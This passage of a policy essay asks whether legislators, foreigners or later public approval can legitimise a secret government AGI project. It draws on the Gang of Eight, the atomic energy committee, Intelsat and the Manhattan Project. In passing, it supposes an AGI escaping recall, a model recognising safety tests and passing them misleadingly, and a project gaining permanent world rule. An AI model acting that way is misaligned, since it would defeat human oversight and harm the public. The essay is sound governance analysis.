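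The best reply is that elected legislators created the central bank, set its goals and can change the bank or its goals by passing a law, so this is what Dahl calls delegation, not guardianship. The Fed also publishes enough for voters to judge whether they want a change. Almost any policy has gains and losses, and Tucker's conditions rule out only the big choices. This is a reasonable defence of ordinary interest rate decisions but a weaker one of the bond purchases.

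The same reply is less convincing for AGI. The Fed can correct a wrong interest rate at its next meeting, but nobody may be able to recall a model that escapes after the board wrongly approves it. Congress could take back the board's powers only while the government still controlled the project. Presidential control would not solve this either. It would give voters one person to blame, but that person would command the AGI and could dismiss anyone who judged it unsafe.

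## Can a few cleared legislators consent for the public?

Congress already supervises secret programmes through delegated oversight, in which a few legislators learn the secrets and monitor the programme on the public's behalf. A government running a secret AGI project could say that the public had consented to its decisions through these legislators. Whether that is true depends on what the legislators know and what they can do about it.

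### What it takes to consent for someone else

Legislators who consent for the public must have the authority to decide, be fully informed, be able to refuse, and answer to voters afterwards. The same conditions apply when surgeons ask an unconscious patient's sister whether to operate. Her answer counts as the patient's only if the patient or the law has given her the right to decide. The surgeons must also explain the risks to her, and stop if she refuses. When the patient wakes up, she can ask for her sister's reasons and choose someone else next time.

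In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued that authority is not enough, because representatives must also act in people's interests and respond to their wishes. In her account, they may sometimes go against those wishes, but then they owe people an explanation. Thomas Hobbes had argued that people who authorise a ruler must treat whatever he does as their own act. Other writers define a representative as someone who must eventually answer for what she did. Pitkin thought both views left out how representatives should act after they are authorised and before they are held to account.

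Pitkin gives legislators wide discretion, which helps the defenders of secret oversight. A senator can protect people's interests without consulting them on every detail. But Pitkin also thought that people must be able to judge and act for themselves to be represented rather than merely looked after. Voters have no wishes about a decision they have never heard of, and a senator sworn to secrecy can't explain her vote to them.

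### The Gang of Eight

The narrowest form of delegated oversight is the Gang of Eight, which Congress created in 1980 after President Carter tried to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling the intelligence committees beforehand. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* recounts that Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents could tell fewer members, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

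The current rules are in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, section 3093 of Title 50. A covert action is an attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American government's part in it. The president must first sign a "finding" that the action supports foreign policy and is important to national security. The finding must name the agencies that will take a significant part and cannot authorise anything that breaks the Constitution or a statute. In an emergency, the president can approve the action first and complete the written finding within 48 hours.

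Normally the finding goes to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the action starts. The president may restrict it to eight people if this is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The eight are the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The president may add other congressional leaders.

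The eight must receive written reasons for the restriction. The other committee members must be told that a finding exists and given a general description of it, so for them it is a shallow secret. Within 180 days, the president must either show the finding to both full committees or give the eight a new statement of reasons. The law doesn't limit how many times the president can give a new statement, so the restriction could last for years.

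A president can also tell no one in Congress in advance, but must then inform the full committees "in a timely fashion". Legislators who revised the law in 1991 took this to mean within a few days. President George H.W. Bush replied that he expected to meet that deadline, but that the Constitution might allow him to wait longer.

The eight legislators make up 1.5 percent of the 535 voting members of Congress. They always include both parties' leaders, so some of the president's opponents hear the secret. But only the voters of four states and four House districts can remove them directly. Everyone else depends on the parties to replace them. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) describes the current contest for Senate majority leader, one of the eight positions, in which Democratic senators will choose between Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen.

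### Decisions the law does not cover

If a president secretly had the CIA use an AGI to disrupt China's AI programme, that would probably be a covert action, and at least the Gang of Eight would normally hear about it beforehand. But training the model at home would not be a covert action, and neither would deciding to make it obey the president alone, even though that decision could matter more to Americans than any operation abroad.

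The definition also leaves out "traditional" military activities. If the armed forces carried out the same attack on China's programme, they might not have to tell the defence committees until afterwards, because the law on sensitive military cyber operations allows 48 hours to notify them. A project inside the Defense Department could become a special access programme, which further restricts who may know about it. The secretary of defense can leave some details of such a programme out of reports to the full defence committees and give them only to the committees' senior members.

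The law forbids covert actions intended to influence American politics, public opinion, policies or media. That would rule out some of the worst uses of an AGI, if officials recognised them as covert actions. Officials have been unsure before about what counts as one. Secrecy News reported that Dennis Blair, President Obama's first Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that neither the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance programme nor the CIA's detention programme was a covert action. In his view, neither should have gone through the Gang of Eight procedure, but officials had restricted information about them anyway.

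They also often tell only the four leaders of the intelligence committees, a practice with no apparent basis in statute or committee rules. Some notifications are spoken briefings that leave no written record, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018).

### Hearing without help, and without a veto

Members of Congress don't need the usual security clearance, because their office entitles them to the classified information their work requires. Their staff do need one, but members have generally had to attend the most restricted briefings without them. In 2006, Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained to President George W. Bush that members in these briefings could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss what they heard with committee colleagues.

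This would be a serious handicap with an AGI project. If a briefer said that the model had passed its safety tests, a senator would need to know whether it could have recognised that it was being tested. She might not think to ask, and if she did, she would have nobody to help her judge the answer.

In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney about the Bush administration's secret surveillance programme. He wrote the letter by hand because he could not show it to his staff, and kept a sealed copy. He said he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the programme. It continued, and when the New York Times revealed it in December 2005, Bush defended it by saying that his administration had briefed congressional leaders more than a dozen times.

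Officials can later present a briefing as a kind of approval, even when nobody asked the legislators to approve anything. Under the U.S. Code, the intelligence committees' approval is not a condition for starting an intelligence activity. Senator Howard Baker had pushed for such a provision in 1980. The eight legislators are therefore entitled to be informed but have no authority to decide, so strictly speaking they cannot consent on the public's behalf.

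Supporters of the procedure say this underrates briefed members' influence. An administration would think carefully before defying the leaders of both parties, whose votes it needs for other things. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who led the House Intelligence Committee, called it "nuts" for briefed members to say they couldn't do anything. He said he had once got a policy changed by complaining to Bush. But Hoekstra, unlike Rockefeller, belonged to Bush's party, and this kind of influence is weakest for the president's opponents, who have the most reason to object.

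Congress could have fixed part of this itself. The 1980 law's sponsors expected the eight briefed members to decide when to tell the full committees, under procedures the committees would write. The committees' rules do not seem to include such procedures, and members have said the restrictions in use came from the executive branch. In 2009 the House committee tried to transfer the power to limit briefings from the president to the committees. Obama's advisers threatened a veto, and Congress settled for requiring written reasons and a 180-day review.

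### What an objector can do

A covert action usually starts with money from a CIA reserve fund, which the agency can spend without asking Congress again, though it must ask for more each year. The eight could urge the committees not to refill the fund, but they would probably have to explain why, and so share the secret. If Congress denies money for an intelligence activity, the agencies may not spend other funds on it.

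This power would be much stronger against an AGI project. No reserve fund could cover a project costing $100 billion a year, so Congress would have to vote for the money repeatedly. Congress could shut the project down, but it would find it harder to block a single decision about an existing model, because using the model once might cost very little.

Budget votes can also happen in secret. The administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program for the 2027 fiscal year, and the breakdown is in a classified schedule. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), that schedule "has the legal status of public law". The committee's rules allow any senator to read the classified annex that contains the schedule, but voters cannot read it. In 2026, a secret request reportedly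 sought $9 billion for chips for the spy agencies, equal to about 11 percent of the published intelligence request. If Congress approved the $9 billion in a classified schedule, the public's representatives would have voted on it, but the public could not find out how much computing power the money had bought or what it was for.

Even committee members can struggle to get their concerns considered. In May 2026 Senator Ron Wyden proposed two amendments to the classified annex about intelligence activities he found deeply troubling. The chairman ruled that he had filed them too late, and the committee upheld the ruling nine to eight, along party lines. Wyden wrote that the majority would not even let him discuss the activities, and that he could not recall the committee refusing to consider such an amendment in his more than 25 years as a member. He and Senator Martin Heinrich voted against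 the bill, but could tell the public only that something in it worried them.

An objector can also speak out in Congress. The Constitution says that members "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber, so prosecutors can't charge a senator for revealing a secret in a floor speech. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, aloud at a subcommittee hearing. The Supreme Court later held that this protection covered what he and his aide did at the hearing, but not arranging private publication.

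The Speech or Debate Clause does not stop the Senate from punishing its own members, and most legislators who objected to secret programs have only hinted at what they knew. Senator Ron Wyden told the Senate in 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law. Two years later, a leak revealed what he meant.

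Both chambers have formal procedures for publishing secrets. Under Senate Resolution 400, which created the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1976, the committee can vote to disclose classified information if it thinks this serves the public interest. If the president objects within five days, the committee can refer the matter to the full Senate, which makes the final decision. House Rule X sets out a similar process. A lone member who objects to a secret program therefore needs a majority of the committee to disclose it and, if the president opposes disclosure, a majority of the chamber.

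So far these rules have worked best for a majority that agrees with the president. Neither chamber appears ever to have used them to publish a secret over a president's objection. The best-known use came in 2018, when the House committee's Republican majority voted to release a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. Trump approved the release within days. He objected when the committee voted to release the Democrats' reply, and the public got a redacted version two weeks later.

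### A committee with real power

Congress once had a much stronger body for overseeing a secret technology. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which existed from 1946 to 1977, had nine members from each chamber. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* calls it one of the most powerful congressional committees in history. It had exclusive control over bills on civilian and military nuclear power, and is the only permanent joint committee in modern times that could write legislation. By law, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme, had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a right the committee used vigorously.

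One of its investigations shows what informed legislators can achieve in secret. In 1960 several members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, with little more than a young American sentry to prevent an unauthorised launch. The committee urged President Kennedy to fit the weapons with electronic locks, and in 1962 he ordered locks for those in Europe. With an expert accompanying them, the members had found a flaw in the control over who could use the bomb, the kind of flaw people would most want someone to find in an AGI project.

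But the committee wanted atomic energy to succeed. Its leaders pressed for the hydrogen bomb and for civilian reactors, and it backed a 1957 law limiting how much the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident. Stanford University's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* credits it with a significant role in encouraging peaceful uses of atomic energy. By the 1970s, critics said the committee protected the industry it was supposed to oversee and was slow to take safety concerns seriously. Because it had exclusive control, they could not easily bring those concerns to another committee. Congress abolished it in September 1977 and divided its work among other committees.

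The committee's power did not make nuclear policy democratic either. The committee deliberated largely in secret, and it had existed for seven years when Dahl made his 1953 complaint about atomic energy policy. Still, the 9/11 Commission proposed it as a model for overseeing the intelligence agencies. Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* (2004) reported that the commissioners thought the existing committees lacked "the power, influence and sustained capability" for the job. They wanted a joint panel that could both authorise programmes and control their money, but Congress did not create one.

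### Notice in 2025 and 2026

Recent military operations suggest that Congress might get little warning of an AGI project's most important decisions. Before American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the administration told Republican leaders, while leading Democrats said they had little or no notice. In January 2026 it told Congress about the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, only after it had begun. Trump said that Congress tended to leak. The following month the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Senator Michael Bennet wrote in the Senate committee's report that they did so "without congressional authorization". Presidents have often briefed congressional leaders selectively in wartime, but telling mainly one's own party removes the main advantage of the Gang of Eight, which is that it includes leaders of both parties.

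Congress has had more help learning about frontier models, largely from the companies. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reported that the briefings covered new models with advanced hacking abilities and the danger to critical infrastructure. In May Anthropic showed the committee's members its Mythos model finding and reasoning through software flaws. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* described the demonstration as one of the first of its kind for Congress. The head of the NSA separately briefed the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee on Mythos.

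These briefings were better than a typical Gang of Eight notification in some ways. Staff attended, and members could watch the model work and did not have to rely on an official's description. But the companies chose what to show, and the committee had no power to stop them from training or using a model. After an earlier briefing on AI models with their safeguards disabled, Representative Andy Ogles said Congress was "light years behind".

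The table compares these arrangements by the four things that consent on the public's behalf requires.

| Arrangement | Authority to decide | Full information | Power to refuse | Answerability to voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang of Eight | None; only a right to be told | Partial, usually without staff help | None; informal influence | Very weak, since voters rarely know what members heard |
| Full intelligence committees | Over bills and budgets | Better, with cleared staff | Indirect, through money and legislation | Weak; some votes are public, but their subjects may be secret |
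| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Over all atomic energy bills | Strong, by law and in practice | Indirect but strong | Weak, because it deliberated largely in secret |
| 2026 briefings on frontier models | None | Whatever the companies and officials showed | None | Weak |

### What a new committee would need

Several members of Congress now want a committee devoted to AI. In September 2026, Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan Senate select committee (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) suggested a select committee with "power and resources" in a November letter to Schumer and Van Hollen. Van Hollen prefers a bipartisan joint committee of both chambers. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also favors a joint committee, and describes automated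 AI research as dangerous and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively.

Select committees vary in their powers. Some only investigate and write reports, while the Senate Intelligence Committee can also write bills. A joint committee overseeing a national AGI project would need at least the old atomic energy committee's right to information, written to cover training runs, accidents and changes to the model's instructions. The Intelligence Authorization Act that Wyden opposed would take a small step in this direction by requiring the Director of National Intelligence to report any novel use of AI to the intelligence committees before the agencies deploy it.

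The committee would also need its own experts, with the same access as the project's engineers. The Office of Technology Assessment used to advise Congress on such matters, but Congress closed it in 1995. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding that expertise, and Van Hollen wants to bring the office back.

The power to refuse is harder to create. Congress cannot give a committee a veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can bind the executive branch only by passing a law through both chambers and presenting it to the president. But the law that set up the project could forbid it from changing who commands the model, or training a more powerful one, until Congress passed another law allowing it. If Congress did nothing, the project would have to wait. The committee could examine the secret details and advise the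 other members, who could read a classified annex or debate in closed session.

Congress can act quickly enough for many of these decisions. It authorised the use of force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That vote also shows the danger of broad wording, which presidents relied on for decades. A president might claim that, as commander in chief, he could ignore the restriction, but he would be breaking a published law.

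Congress could forbid some kinds of AI development without delegating the decision to a few cleared members. Hickenlooper wants Congress to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves with little human involvement, and Van Hollen wants to ban forms of it that could let AI evade human control. Aschenbrenner's project would depend on AI speeding up AI research. All 535 members could debate in public whether to allow that, without knowing anything about the project's methods.

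To make its members answerable to voters, the committee could publish how each member voted and a general description of the decision. Voters would then know which members had approved a more powerful model, even if they did not yet know everything it could do. A third of the committee's members could have the right to force the full chamber to vote on releasing more information. Congress could also limit members' terms on the committee and let other committees hold hearings, which would make the committee less likely to end up promoting the project, as the atomic energy committee promoted reactors.

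## Can one country's institutions decide for people outside it?

Even if Congress had its own experts and real power to stop the project, it would answer only to Americans, who make up about 4.2 percent of the world's population. An American AGI could put an accountant in Nairobi out of work or disable China's missiles, but neither she nor people in China can vote in American elections. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that a nationalised American project would exclude the other 95.8 percent from ownership and influence. Whether that makes its decisions illegitimate depends on who has a right to a say in them.

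### Everyone affected, or everyone coerced?

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Dahl thought in 1970 that this was probably the best general rule anyone would find, but he saw that it could give people outside a country a claim to vote in its elections. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, recall his story of a Latin American friend who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

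Robert Goodin's 2007 article *Enfranchising All Affected Interests* made the principle more precise and much more demanding. *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics* (Koenig-Archibugi 2016) explains his reasoning. Nobody can identify the people a decision actually affects until it has been made, and the decision depends on who takes part. If only Americans vote and they choose to build AGI, it may affect the whole world, but a worldwide vote might have rejected it. Goodin therefore argued for including everyone whom any possible option might affect, even options not on the agenda. That could justify giving virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything. The only limit he accepted was to count probable effects but not merely possible ones.

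Koenig-Archibugi thinks the principle is still usable, because early decisions restrict later ones. A decision about whom the AGI obeys, or whether a government may use it against other countries, would probably affect everyone. Once firm rules were in place, a decision about where to build the next data centre would mainly affect people nearby. Foreigners therefore have the strongest claim to a say in the project's aims and rules, which governments also have the least security reason to keep secret.

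Goodin also suggested that, if a worldwide vote is impractical, a world body with limited powers could hear appeals from people harmed by the decisions of states where they have no vote. Failing that, international law could oblige those states to pay compensation. Neither would help against a project whose existence is secret. If a hidden AGI crashed a country's currency, people there might blame speculators, and they could hardly appeal against a decision they had never heard of.

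A narrower principle gives a say only to people whom a government coerces. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) uses it to argue that a democracy may not close its borders without justifying this to foreigners. Coercion subjects one person to another's will, so a democrat who accepts that people are free and equal must think that those under coercion should be able to take part in deciding how the government uses it. Border guards coerce foreigners as well as citizens. Abizadeh also argues that a country's citizens can't settle by a vote who should count as "the people", since someone would first have to decide who could vote on that. His argument doesn't need the all-affected principle, though he doesn't reject it.

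On this view, the accountant in Nairobi has no claim if an American AGI merely does her job more cheaply, but people in China would have one if the United States used the AGI to disable their defences or threatened to do so. If only force and threats counted, a completely secret project might give foreigners no claim until it was used, because a government can't threaten people with a weapon they don't know about. Koenig-Archibugi replies that the test should be the capacity to coerce, because whether a government uses force depends on who takes part in the decision. Foreigners would then have a claim as soon as the project could coerce them, whether or not they knew it.

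Manipulation is a harder case for the narrower principle. Abizadeh takes his account of autonomy from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought that manipulation, like coercion, subjects people to someone else's will. An AGI that secretly swayed a foreign election might not coerce any voters, so a principle that covered only coercion would give them no say over one of the likelier uses of a secret system.

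Abizadeh's critics would give a democratic say to even fewer people. In *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), David Miller argues that preventing people from doing something differs from coercing them and need not undermine their autonomy, so border controls give foreigners no democratic rights. Abizadeh stood by his conclusion in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010). Another reply, *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, holds that a state needs democratic approval only from people who are subject to its coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. This standard might exclude a traveller turned away at an airport, but it would include nearly everyone on earth if AGI gave one country lasting control over the others.

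### Do size and permanence make a difference?

Governments constantly make decisions that affect foreigners. When the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, companies in Brazil may pay more to borrow dollars, but few people think Brazilians should elect the Fed's governors. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that arguments for global democracy don't explain clearly enough what is wrong with being affected. A shop that loses customers to a better shop is worse off, but nobody has necessarily wronged it.

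Two contributors to Fung and Gray's book add reasons not to give outsiders a vote. Anna Stilz argues giving them one could stop a group with shared values and priorities from governing itself. Joseph Carens, writing about immigration, thinks the content of a decision usually matters more than who takes part in making it. A firm rule against attacking other countries might protect the accountant in Nairobi better than one vote among billions.

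These replies work for most decisions, but they weaken as the effects grow. Fung and Gray use the example of Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Even if every American approved, people in the path of those storms would have a serious complaint. But large countries' greenhouse gas emissions already threaten islands whose inhabitants have no say over them, so the size of its effects alone doesn't set AGI apart. One could conclude either that an AGI project is as acceptable as current climate policy or that both are illegitimate.

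The possibility of a permanent lead makes a clearer difference. Foreigners who dislike an American decision can usually retaliate, bargain, find other trading partners or wait for the next president, which is partly why it is tolerable for states to decide alone. If AGI gave the United States a lead that nobody could close, foreigners would lose these options, and a bad decision could last indefinitely.

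### How the first project might come to rule the world

Forethought explains how the first AGI project could turn into a world government without anyone planning it. If engineers can make AGI do what they intend, the project's governing board will probably have the final say over how it and the systems it builds behave. If those systems improve quickly enough to become superintelligent, the board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The board could choose to share this power, but nobody could force it to.

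The chance of permanent rule depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and whether the project can manage without outside help. Forethought admits that nobody knows how likely it is. It also describes a future in which progress hits bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. But even if the chance were small, people outside the United States would have good reason to want assurances, because they might have no way to undo such rule.

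In this scenario, the American voters who authorised the project would be choosing a government for everyone else. The project would both affect and coerce people everywhere, possibly permanently, so people outside the United States should have a say under either the all-affected principle or the narrower one about coercion.

Other countries might prevent this by demanding that the United States share the model's weights, and threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment if it refused. Secrecy would make that harder. Satellites might show them the data centres, but not how close the project was to superintelligence, so they could easily act too late. Forethought expects the prospect of world government to tempt outsiders to steal the weights, cut corners on safety or bomb data centres. It therefore wants the project to give them large benefits and credibly promise to respect their sovereignty.

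Forethought favors having a group of democracies, rather than the whole world, govern the project. It doubts that the United States would accept global democracy, and it thinks most of the benefit comes from not leaving one person in charge. Going from one person to several hundred million multiplies the number of people represented by more than 100 million, while including all 8 billion would multiply it again by only ten or a few tens. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the project.

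Comparing the numbers gives a good argument against dictatorship, but it doesn't show that the people left out have no right to a say. They could reply that nobody asked them, however many people the democracies already represented. The survey is a reason to worry about what a global electorate would choose, but the same worry could justify disenfranchising many citizens of democracies.

A government could limit its power over foreigners without giving them votes. *Global democracy* (Goodin, 2010) points out that the early steps toward democracy within countries included limits on arbitrary rule and ways to hold the sovereign accountable, and that votes for all came later. For an AGI project, a comparable start would be public rules about its use abroad and a forum where other governments could complain, though both would require the United States to admit that the project existed.

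### Letting the world buy shares

Bostrom would include people in other countries by letting them buy shares. In one version of his open global investment model, a single American company, "AGI Corp", develops AGI and sells shares worldwide. Individuals, pension funds and foreign governments, including rivals such as China, can buy them, perhaps with a 20 percent limit for any one country. The American government regulates the company and can stop it from releasing a dangerous AI system, but promises not to nationalise it. To make that promise more credible, the company might put some of its data centres abroad. The proposal can also work with several competing companies, which is closer to the present situation.

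He argues that this would be fairer than a national project, and compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had one, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for share ownership worldwide at between 0.90 and 0.92.

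That is a small improvement, and it is measured in wealth rather than votes. Bostrom suggests several classes of shares, with one, ten or a thousand votes each as an illustration, and those with the most votes might go to the founders and other key parties. If 1 percent of the shares carried a thousand votes each and the rest carried one, that 1 percent would have about 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom says that voting rights would ideally be widely spread. Even then, the accountant in Nairobi would have far less influence than a rich investor, unless a government or charity bought shares on her behalf.

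In the online discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, one defender of the plan emphasised that anything the company did would need the support of both its owners and the American government. This is a real check that a national project would lack. But foreign shareholders could not overrule the government if it vetoed a sale of AGI abroad.

AGI Corp could sell shares to the public and still keep its weights and training methods secret, as Lockheed Martin does with its classified work. The American government could vet its engineers and restrict what foreign investors learned. It would be much harder to hide the company's existence, its spending or who controlled it, because investors need to know what they are buying. Bostrom recognises that disclosure could help competitors, and suggests that American regulators might grant exemptions or that the company might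 list its shares somewhere with weaker rules, such as the Cayman Islands. The more the company used these options, the less its shareholders could control it. If the government classified the latest model's capabilities, most shareholders would be voting on how to use the model without knowing what it could do.

### A jointly owned project

Governments have shared control of an important technology before. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built a satellite communications network alone in the 1960s, but it wanted to win friends in its contest with the Soviet Union. So in 1964 it set up Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The American share of the votes began at 60.1 percent and could not fall below 50.5 percent. Important decisions also needed another 12.5 percent of the votes,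 which the Americans could not get without some European support. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed after 60 days.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this design. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could decide most things alone. Releasing a model, or changing whom it serves, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders would hold 67 percent of the equity, enough to outvote everyone else if they all agreed.

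The founding countries would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and leaders in every founding country could shut down the data centres, to stop the United States from taking over. Other countries could invest and vote, and even those that stayed out would receive some of the profits and a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. In return, they would need the project's permission to train their own frontier models. Forethought admits that the small group of founding countries is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks this may be the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything.

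The project's existence, membership and voting rules could not be secret, because the project would publicly invite countries to join and ask the rest to give up competing projects. Outsiders would also need to know what the model was forbidden to do before they could place much trust in the promise about sovereignty. The founders could keep the weights and training methods secret, but they would have to share test results and accident reports with one another, because a government can't sensibly vote to release a model it knows nothing about. In most countries this would probably mean showing the evidence to a few cleared officials, which would raise the same doubts about whether they can consent for everyone else.

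More partners would also mean more chances for a leak. A reader of the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading, and that this could be reason enough to reject the idea. The original Intelsat had an easier task because its members had free access to its inventions and technical data, while their armed forces kept separate, secret satellites. Even so, American export controls made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from the military systems. For AGI, Forethought suggests giving full access only to a few founders, which would protect the secrets better but leave most members relying on what the founders told them.

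Intelsat's members signed temporary terms and promised to negotiate permanent ones later. The permanent terms took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 percent. The United States had expected to lose influence because it knew other countries would catch up. Forethought proposes permanent terms for AGI within five years of its arrival or by 2045, whichever is sooner. But AGI might widen the American lead. By the time negotiations began, the United States might no longer need its partners' money or chips, and the partners would have little left to bargain with except the ability to shut down the data centres.

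## Can public approval come after the decision?

Officials who cannot consult the public before making a secret decision may promise to explain themselves later. If the public approves the decision after the government reveals it, the officials can claim that approval as retrospective ratification.

Private law allows approval after the fact. Suppose an agent buys a house for a client without asking her. The client can adopt the purchase as her own, but in American law her approval generally binds her only if she knew the important facts when she gave it, such as the price and any cracks in the foundations. Her approval would also mean little if she could not refuse, for example because the agent had already sold her old home to pay for the new one. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that people's acceptance of a political power does not justify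 it if the power itself produced that acceptance.

Later approval of a secret decision could therefore count if officials have released the facts, people can still refuse, and the decision has not shaped the people who approve it. American nuclear decisions have twice been put to something like this test. The public learned of the atomic bomb when the government used it, and of the debate over the hydrogen bomb when a senator accidentally revealed it.

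### How the bomb got its money

In late 1941 President Roosevelt left atomic policy to five men. According to the official history in Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they were Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army Chief of Staff George Marshall, and two scientific administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Wallace's successor, Harry Truman, learned about the bomb only when he became president.

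At first the army funded the Manhattan Project with money that Congress had granted for other purposes. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, described the usual trick in a 1965 interview (the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*). A bill might include $55 million for something that cost $50 million, and the extra $5 million would go to the bomb.

By 1944 the Manhattan Project needed new money. In February Stimson, Marshall and Bush briefed Speaker Sam Rayburn and the majority and minority leaders of the House, and four senators were told about the project in June. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry 2010) quotes Groves's account of the House meeting. In that account, the visitors explained the costs, the schedule, the science and what the weapon might do, and the congressmen approved "without reservation". The army would tell Rayburn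 in advance where the money was hidden in a bill, and the three leaders would ask a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items. By the end of 1946 the project had spent $2.19 billion.

Pry uses this history to reject what he calls the myth that Congress played no part. Seven members did know and agree, but Congress had 531 members, and the seven helped the project most by stopping the others from asking questions. They also kept the press quiet. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the reporter Catie Edmondson retells Rayburn's story of catching one of the seven with a journalist and telling the journalist that a good American would not print what he had heard.

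Other members of Congress did ask about the project. Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, began to look into it, but Stimson persuaded him to wait until after the war. In February 1945, Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, wrote in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that the project employed 120,000 people, that rumours of waste were spreading, and that members showed "growing restlessness and impatience". His department had refused to let Truman's committee visit the plutonium works in Washington State. He had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion, then declined to answer several questions.

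Albert Engel, a Republican on the subcommittee that approved the army's money, now threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson suggested showing him a rough list of the project's spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Engel and four colleagues toured the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that spring. By then the project had spent most of its money, so they could do little more than check for waste.

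Soviet intelligence knew about the project a year before Rayburn was briefed. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* dates the first discovery of Soviet spying at the Berkeley laboratory to February 1943. A Soviet agent later obtained technical information from the Chicago laboratory. The most useful material came from Los Alamos, where the physicist Klaus Fuchs and the army sergeant David Greenglass were spies, and American investigators discovered this only after the war. They found no German or Japanese spies. The secrecy therefore worked against Germany and Japan, the enemies Groves had in mind, but not against the Soviet Union, which became America's nuclear rival.

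Secrecy also kept the public from noticing when the main reason for the project disappeared. The United States had begun it because it feared a German bomb. In November 1944, American investigators captured documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos the next month. Voters and most of Congress did not know about the project, so they could not ask whether it should continue or against whom a bomb would be used.

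### The debate inside the project

In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and scientific administrators, to advise on atomic policy. It soon recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning and as early as possible. Scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, objected in a report dated 11 June. They wanted a demonstration first and warned that a surprise attack could start an arms race, which secrecy would not prevent.

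Four leading physicists who advised the committee, including Robert Oppenheimer, wrote five days after the Franck Report that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". According to the Nuclear Museum, it is unclear whether Stimson ever saw the Franck Report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted it, later described a "soundproof wall" around the scientists. He said they could write to Washington, or even go there, but nobody responded. The project's managers also inked over some sentences in every copy of the report, according to a note to the online edition of *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (1945).

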